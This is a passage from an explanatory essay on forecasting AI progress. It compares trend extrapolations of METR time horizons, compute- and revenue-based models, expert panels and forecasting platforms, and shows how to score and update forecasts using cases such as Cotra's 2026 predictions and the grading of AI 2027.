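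The similar dates in the table are weaker support than they appear. Several of the methods use Anthropic's ratings, its staff's reports or METR's assessment of the company, so something peculiar to Anthropic would affect all of those methods. The ratings also show no trend for fully autonomous work, whose share was still zero in August.

The evidence supports the direction of the update better than its size. Even the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times, is faster than most earlier models assumed, and The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon." Thezvi thinks the project moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Naam objects to both the old and new dates because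 the length of task that agents inside OpenAI complete 80% of the time has grown much more slowly than such forecasts imply. His data are about reliable work without help, which a company would need from agents before it fired its researchers.

### Compute and revenue as starting points

Some forecasting models don't use benchmark trends. In a 2020 report known as Bio Anchors, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI model that could transform the economy, and when someone could afford it. She used the human brain as a guide to the size of the model, then multiplied by the amount of training data and by the "effective horizon length", which is how much experience, in seconds, it takes to tell whether a change to the model improved it. The horizon is short for predicting the next word, because feedback comes almost at once, but it can be years for founding a company.

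If the effective horizon is an hour instead of a second, training takes 3,600 times as much computation. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that adds three years to the forecast. This approach can produce a date even for abilities on which AI still scores zero. However, plausible horizons range from seconds to years, and nobody can measure the horizon directly.

Davidson's 2023 compute-based model added a feedback loop in which AI automates some tasks before others, and this automation speeds up both research and investment. The result depends strongly on how much more effective compute it takes to automate all cognitive tasks than the first fifth of them. Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model links a similar account of automation to a model of the whole economy, in which investors decide how much to spend on chips based on the returns they expect. These models are most useful for testing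 how assumptions about investment and automation fit together. Both take the compute threshold for full automation as an input, so they can't provide independent evidence of where it lies.

Another possible trend to extend is AI revenue, which the AI Futures Project's August update discusses alongside uplift. Its advantage is that customers pay for work that is useful to them, whereas high benchmark scores don't guarantee usefulness. Suppose AI companies earn $100 billion a year, and a forecaster expects large-scale automation once they earn $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of the world's output. That 100-fold increase takes 4.2 years if revenue triples every year and 2.2 years if it grows eightfold every year, the annualized rate that Todd found for 2026.

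Eightfold growth can't last long at that size, since one more year of it would bring revenue to $80 trillion. Revenue also depends on prices, and a company can earn a lot from AI that helps workers without replacing them. For an event inside AI companies, such as the one Clark forecasts, revenue mainly helps predict how much money will be available for chips.

### Mixing scenarios

A forecaster who has several plausible models can combine them by giving each a weight. The overall probability is the weighted average of the probabilities under each model. In this invented example, the event is full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028:

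| Scenario | Weight | Chance by the end of 2028 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: AI speeds up its own development | 40% | 90% | 36 points |
| Middle: the recent trend continues | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
| Plateau: progress slows sharply | 20% | 5% | 1 point |
| Total | 100% | | 57% |

The total is close to Clark's 60%. Moving 20 points of weight from the fast scenario to the plateau lowers the total to 40% without changing the trend lines. Cutting the probability under the middle scenario from 50% to 35%, which would be a big change to a trend model, lowers the total only to 51%. The weights therefore need as much justification as the trend lines, but published forecasts usually explain the weights in a sentence or two.

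One way to justify the plateau's weight is a rule of thumb for things with no known lifespan. If we are looking at a trend at a random moment in its life, the chance that it lasts another *y* years after lasting *x* years is

x ÷ (x + y)

METR's series goes back nearly eight years, and the end of 2028 is about two years away. By this rule, the long trend has about a 79% chance of lasting until then, which leaves 21% for a break and fits the table well. But the faster trend began only about two years ago, so it has roughly an even chance of ending by the same date. Progress could then return to the old pace instead of reaching a plateau, which would make some slower version of the middle scenario more likely. The rule is crude because it ignores everything known about chips, money and research methods, but it gives a starting point that doesn't depend on the forecaster's mood, and anyone who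 departs from it can explain why.

Averaging probabilities is also safer than averaging dates. If the event happens in 2027 in one scenario, in 2029 in another and never in a third, the dates have no average, but you can still average the probabilities that it happens by the end of 2028.

### Expert panels and forecasting platforms

Surveys and forecasting platforms combine many people's judgements, and their dates are mostly later:

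| Forecast | Event | Date or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that a company prefers to all human researchers | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI R&D with no people involved | 60% by the end of 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None |
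| FRI experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| FRI superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 | It happens before 2100 |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good forecasting record. About 1,800 people had forecast the easier Metaculus question and about 1,900 the harder one.

The condition in FRI's survey makes its dates earlier than unconditional dates would be. The experts' median chance that most of the panel will agree on AGI before 2100 was 80%. If half of that chance falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%, so the unconditional median is later than 2050. This calculation is rough because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

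The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that nobody slows development, and this condition works in the same direction. For example, a forecaster might give a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows development and a 20% chance if somebody does. If the forecaster thinks a slowdown has a 25% chance of happening, the unconditional forecast is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. The head of a leading AI company has called for a slowdown, so forecasters can't ignore the possibility.

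Even without these conditions, the forecasts would be far apart because they are about such different events. A system could take over AI research without meeting the FRI definition or the harder Metaculus one. Both groups also answered before METR published its assessment in November, so some may have changed their dates. But definitions and timing don't easily explain a gap of more than 20 years. People who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 usually also expect it to produce the remaining abilities within a few years, and the FRI experts evidently don't. It would be useful to ask the panel when AGI would arrive if AI research were fully automated in 2027.

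### What a published forecast should state

Other people can check a forecast only if its author publishes enough to recalculate it and, later, to judge whether it came true. That requires:

1. The exact event, including what evidence would count and who decides. This is especially important for an ability that a company might never demonstrate in public.
2. The date of the forecast and the last data it uses.
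3. Probabilities for several dates. "Likely in 2027" could mean 55% or 90%, and a median alone doesn't show whether the forecaster considers 2040 plausible.
4. Every condition, with an estimate of how likely it is to hold.
5. The threshold and the range for each parameter, along with the code. Lifland and Jurkovic published theirs, which allowed titotal to examine the model in detail.
6. The weight on each curve shape or scenario, the reason for it, and the result with different weights.
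7. The model's own output and the forecaster's final number, with an explanation of the difference. Lifland's 2030 is much easier to assess next to the 2027 and 2028 that his models gave.
8. Earlier versions and known mistakes, left where readers can find them.

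## Scoring past forecasts and updating

Few people check forecasts once their dates arrive, but the State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the coming year, grades its own. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. A full-hit rate of 48% would be excellent for predictions that most people thought unlikely but poor for ones that looked safe, and readers can't tell which these were because the count doesn't include probabilities.

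### How to score a forecast

For an event that either happens or doesn't, forecasters often use the Brier score:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If AI R&D is fully automated by the end of 2028, Clark's 60% will score 0.16 and a critic's 10% will score 0.81. If it isn't, Clark will score 0.36 and the critic 0.01.

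Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 60% and reports 60% expects a score of 0.24, but reporting 90% to sound decisive raises the expected score to 0.33. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. But one event isn't enough to show who forecasts better. Even if 60% is exactly right, a critic who gave a lower probability will get the better score 40% of the time.

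For a quantity such as the time horizon, the forecaster should record an interval as well as a middle estimate. A proper rule for intervals adds a penalty for missing to the interval's width:

score = width + 2 ÷ (1 − stated coverage) × distance by which the outcome misses

For an interval meant to contain the outcome 60% of the time, the multiplier is 5. Very wide intervals therefore score badly even when they contain the outcome, as do narrow ones that miss it. Measuring width and distance in doublings makes sense for quantities that grow exponentially.

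Doublings of the time horizon aren't all equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so a line fitted to those years may exaggerate how fast they were improving.

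The forecaster also has to fix the measure in advance, as when fitting a trend. Otherwise the result can change after the forecast for reasons unrelated to AI.

Finally, a score means little without a baseline. The natural baseline is a plain extrapolation made on the same day from the same data, because a forecaster who can't beat it has added nothing by using judgement.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

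On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that she started from Claude Opus 4.5's record of about five hours and the trend since 2019, in which time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year. This gave somewhat under 20 hours for December, which she raised to 24 because the recent pace might have been faster than the long-run one.

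Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours. Because the measurement was so noisy, Cotra gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. METR's set had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. On 5 March she wrote that a time horizon of 24 hours was no longer very plausible for December, and guessed it would be over 100 hours.

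Her forecast rose so much because she started from a higher level and expected faster growth. Her January median implied a doubling time of about 174 days. At that pace, 12 hours in February would grow to about 45 hours by the end of December. Measured in doublings, the higher starting level therefore accounts for less than half of the increase, and faster expected growth accounts for the rest.

METR's November results put GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, at about a work week, or 40 hours. The next table compares this with plain extrapolations from Claude Opus 4.5, using the doubling times METR had published by January:

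| Forecast | 3 September 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 196 days (trend since 2019) | 13 hours | 20 hours |
| Doubling every 165 days (since 2023) | 16 hours | 26 hours |
| Doubling every 109 days (since 2024) | 29 hours | 62 hours |
| Cotra, January | | 24 hours (15 to 40) |
| Cotra, March | | over 100 hours |
| METR's result for GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours | |

A model had therefore reached the top of her January range almost four months early. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 85 hours by the deadline. Her January median would then be 1.8 doublings too low, only slightly better than the long trend she started from, which would be 2.1 doublings too low. The March figure would be about a quarter of a doubling too high.

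Cotra's interval would score worse than her median. It runs from 15 to 40 hours, a width of 1.4 doublings, and an outcome of 85 hours is 1.1 doublings above its upper end, for a score of 6.9. The range of the three plain trend lines, 20 to 62 hours, would score 3.9 if someone had offered it as a 60% interval. If the year instead ended at 40 hours, Cotra's interval would score slightly better, 1.4 compared with 1.6.

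One miss doesn't show that her intervals are generally too narrow, because outcomes should exceed an 80th percentile one time in five. METR also changed its tasks twice after she wrote, first in January with *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 15 days later, and again in November. But GPT-6 Astra's horizon would be 24 hours on the old tasks only if the new ones had inflated it by two-thirds, which is more than the January revision raised GPT-5's.

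Cotra also doubts that the time horizon will mean much beyond about a hundred hours. People routinely split a month-long project into smaller pieces, which they can rarely do with an hour of debugging. If AI agents could manage 80-hour tasks and divide larger projects among themselves, they might be able to work on projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly could take two months. One of her colleagues suggests measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person. Long-range forecasters have to settle this now, because their thresholds may lie in the range where the current measure stops making sense.

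### Other trend forecasts that missed

Like Cotra's forecast, a recent one in *Think Fast* was too slow. The study measured the time horizon of models that have to answer without writing out any reasoning. From data up to April 2026, it made a median prediction that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the September model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model nearly saturates the tasks, but even the low end of the wider range, 8 minutes, is above the level predicted for 2028.

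Predictions of a slowdown have not done well so far either. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, found that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year. That reasoning may still prove right, since the forecast has another year to run.

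Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reviewed his arguments for very rapid progress that year, which might have meant an 8-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 had just reached 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps, and gave less weight to the fastest scenarios. He could make this update because he had worked out in advance what a fast year would look like.

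Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*, Greenblatt gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes it had defined the event precisely and added milestones. Without milestones, nobody could say in 2026 whether the prediction was on course. Under his own definition, Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

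### How AI 2027 did in its first year

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions of *AI 2027*, a scenario they had co-written. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* measures the actual pace of progress on each quantity as a share of the predicted pace. Averaged over categories of prediction, progress ran at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

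The two methods can give very different results when some categories contain more predictions than others. Suppose a scenario contains ten benchmark predictions, all progressing at 90% of the predicted pace, and one prediction each about revenue and uplift, both at 40%. The average over predictions is 82%, but the average over categories is 57%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the category average, which is sensible because ten benchmarks are likely to rise together and shouldn't count as ten separate successes. It also gives the lower score, which is some reassurance when authors grade their own forecasts.

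The scenario's forecast of a best score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 was clearly too high. In August 2025, a commenter in the thread by tdo noted that the best score had risen from about 64% when the scenario came out to 75%, roughly half the predicted gain.

The grade for uplift may be too harsh. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explains that the scenario assumed too much uplift in early 2025 because METR's trial, in which AI slowed programmers down, hadn't come out yet. By late 2025, uplift had risen to about the level the group had assumed for the start of the year. Measured against the scenario's starting point, that looks like no progress, even though uplift had grown. A grader can avoid this problem by scoring the starting level and the growth separately.

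The AI Futures Project also used the grade to update its dates. The scenario came out in April 2025 and described a takeoff (the step from automated coding to superintelligence) 21 to 33 months later, during 2027. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030. Nine months later, it moved its forecasts earlier again because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, so one year's pace did not reliably predict the next year's.

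### Benchmarks, uplift and real work

By November 2026, AI progress appeared ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on some measures and behind it on others. Thezvi considers the speed-up METR found in AI research several months ahead of the scenario. Time horizons were well behind. According to Naam, a chart published with the scenario had AI finishing months-long tasks by then, whereas METR's results showed a horizon of about a week. Inside OpenAI, the horizon at 80% success was only minutes. One overall grade would hide these differences, so it is better to score forecasts of benchmarks, research speed and practical use separately.

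In the AI Digest survey covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Cotra overestimated 2025 progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered. But she badly underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. She expected it to reach about $17 billion in December 2025, and it reached $30.5 billion. This is the opposite of the error many people expect from enthusiasts, whom they assume to be too optimistic about usefulness.

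Part of the revenue miss may come from a wrong starting value. The survey gave $4.5 billion, but an acquaintance of hers found it was probably closer to $6.4 billion. With that figure, her growth factor of 3.8 would have given about $24 billion and halved the error. A forecaster should therefore check the starting value before concluding that the trend was wrong.

### Panels and platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022, before it set up its current panel. The median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median AI expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, about ten years before the superforecasters' median date and five years before the experts'.

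Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about politics and economics, where assuming slow change usually works well. On a benchmark that improves quickly, the same assumption leads to large errors. It may still work well for questions about jobs or the economy, where change has been slower. Their record in forecasting AI progress on mathematics problems is therefore a stronger reason to discount their benchmark forecasts than to discount their dates for AGI.

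Metaculus forecasts for the first general AI system have moved later, even though AI improved greatly and benchmark scores rose. In December 2024, forecasters gave such a system an even chance of arriving by 2031. In July 2026, the even-chance date was October 2032.

This needn't be a contradiction. Forecasters learn little from rising scores if they already expected them. A forecast can also move later just because time passes without the event. Suppose someone gives the event a 20% chance of happening in 2025 or 2026, 30% in the four years after that, and 5% in each later year. The median is the end of 2030. If 2026 ends without the event, 80 points of probability remain, and the first 40 of those cover the years through 2032. The median is now the end of 2032, two years later than before, although the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about anything.

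Because the Metaculus definition includes robotics, faster progress in mathematics or coding may hardly change when the last requirement is met. Some of the movement in the forecast may also come from changes in who answers the question.

### Radiologists and robotaxis

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Programs did get good at finding particular abnormalities in scans, but hospitals were still hiring and training radiologists in 2025. Besides reading images, radiologists advise other doctors and carry out procedures. Hinton later said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant image analysis.

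In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla did not begin a robotaxi service until June 2025, when it started a small one in Austin with an employee in each car. By then, Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Full automation of driving was possible, but it came later than Musk had predicted and spread city by city.

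Hinton wrongly generalized from one task to a whole job, while Musk underestimated how long it would take to make a working system reliable enough to use without supervision. Someone who extrapolates from coding benchmarks to all of AI research could make either mistake.

These are only two cases, though, and people remember them because the predictions failed. Nobody has drawn a fair sample of past automation forecasts and counted how many came too early. Other forecasts from the same years were far too late, such as those for the Mathematical Olympiad. The two cases support allowing extra time between a capability and a fully automated job, but they don't show how much. Software companies can test and replace their own tools much faster than hospitals can, so the delay inside an AI company could be far shorter.

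### Which results should move which part of the forecast

A trend forecast has several parts, and most new results bear on only one or two of them:

| New result | What to change | What to leave mostly alone |
|---|---|---|
| One model far above the trend line | The present level, by part of the surprise | The growth rate |
| Several records above the line on unchanged tasks | The growth rate | The target |
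| A new edition of the tasks | All points in the series, recalculated together | The view of how fast AI is improving, until old models have been rerun |
| Faster AI research | The growth rate, depending on the cause | The abilities required |
| Progress on judgement tasks | The chance that AI can do the untested parts of the job | The pace of coding progress |
| More use or revenue | Dates for adoption, and money for chips | Present capability |
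| A missed deadline | The probabilities of all later dates | The order in which abilities are expected to arrive |

How much of a surprise to accept depends on how noisy the measurement is. If the trend's typical error for the next model is T and the measurement's typical error is M, both in doublings, then

share of the surprise to accept = T² ÷ (T² + M²)

For example, Cotra's January pace implied about 6.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but METR measured 12, a surprise of 0.9 doublings. METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours corresponds to an M of about 0.93. With a T of 0.5, which is a guess, the forecaster should accept 22% of the surprise, which raises the estimate to 7.4 hours. With a T of 1, which suits someone who suspects the pace has changed, the estimate rises to 9 hours. Cotra updated further because she had other evidence, and the result for GPT-6 Astra suggests she was right to.

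When a growth rate changes, the forecast should depend on the cause. Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of Anthropic's acceleration to increased spending and other inputs, whereas METR attributes most of it to AI. The pace should fall back when spending slows if spending is the cause, but it could keep rising if AI is. A forecaster who can't tell which explanation is right should raise the near-term growth rate and put some weight on both outcomes after that.

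A change in coding forecasts shouldn't carry over fully to research forecasts. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its probability of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%, which multiplies the odds by a little over two. It changed its short-term forecasts much more for large software tasks that need few new ideas and are easy to check. It forecast that by the end of 2026 the time horizon on these tasks would be years to decades at 50% reliability, but only hours or days at 90%. The larger change for these tasks is sensible because the new evidence was mostly about software of that kind.

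Small changes on judgement tasks deserve more attention than another record in coding. METR's staff rejected all the evaluations that AI models designed. But Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". METR has few such tasks, so one borderline result should change a forecast only a little. If several new models clear the bar on fresh tasks, forecasters who doubt that AI can do research without people should change their probabilities a lot.

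Heavier use is weaker evidence that AI agents have become more capable. OpenAI reported in its November update that its median researcher's daily use of coding agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October, up 62% in a month. Researchers may use agents more because the agents improved or because the researchers learned to run more of them at once. The figure should first change forecasts of adoption and of spending on computing power.

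Forecasters who have used all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go, so they can also check their past revisions for a pattern. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier in three updates in a row during 2026. This is only a weak sign that the group has been reacting too slowly, because three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time even if each were equally likely to go either way. Greenblatt's expectations give a clearer sign. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR then reported a doubling of the pace at Anthropic. After such a large error, a forecaster should widen the range for research speed as well as move its centre.
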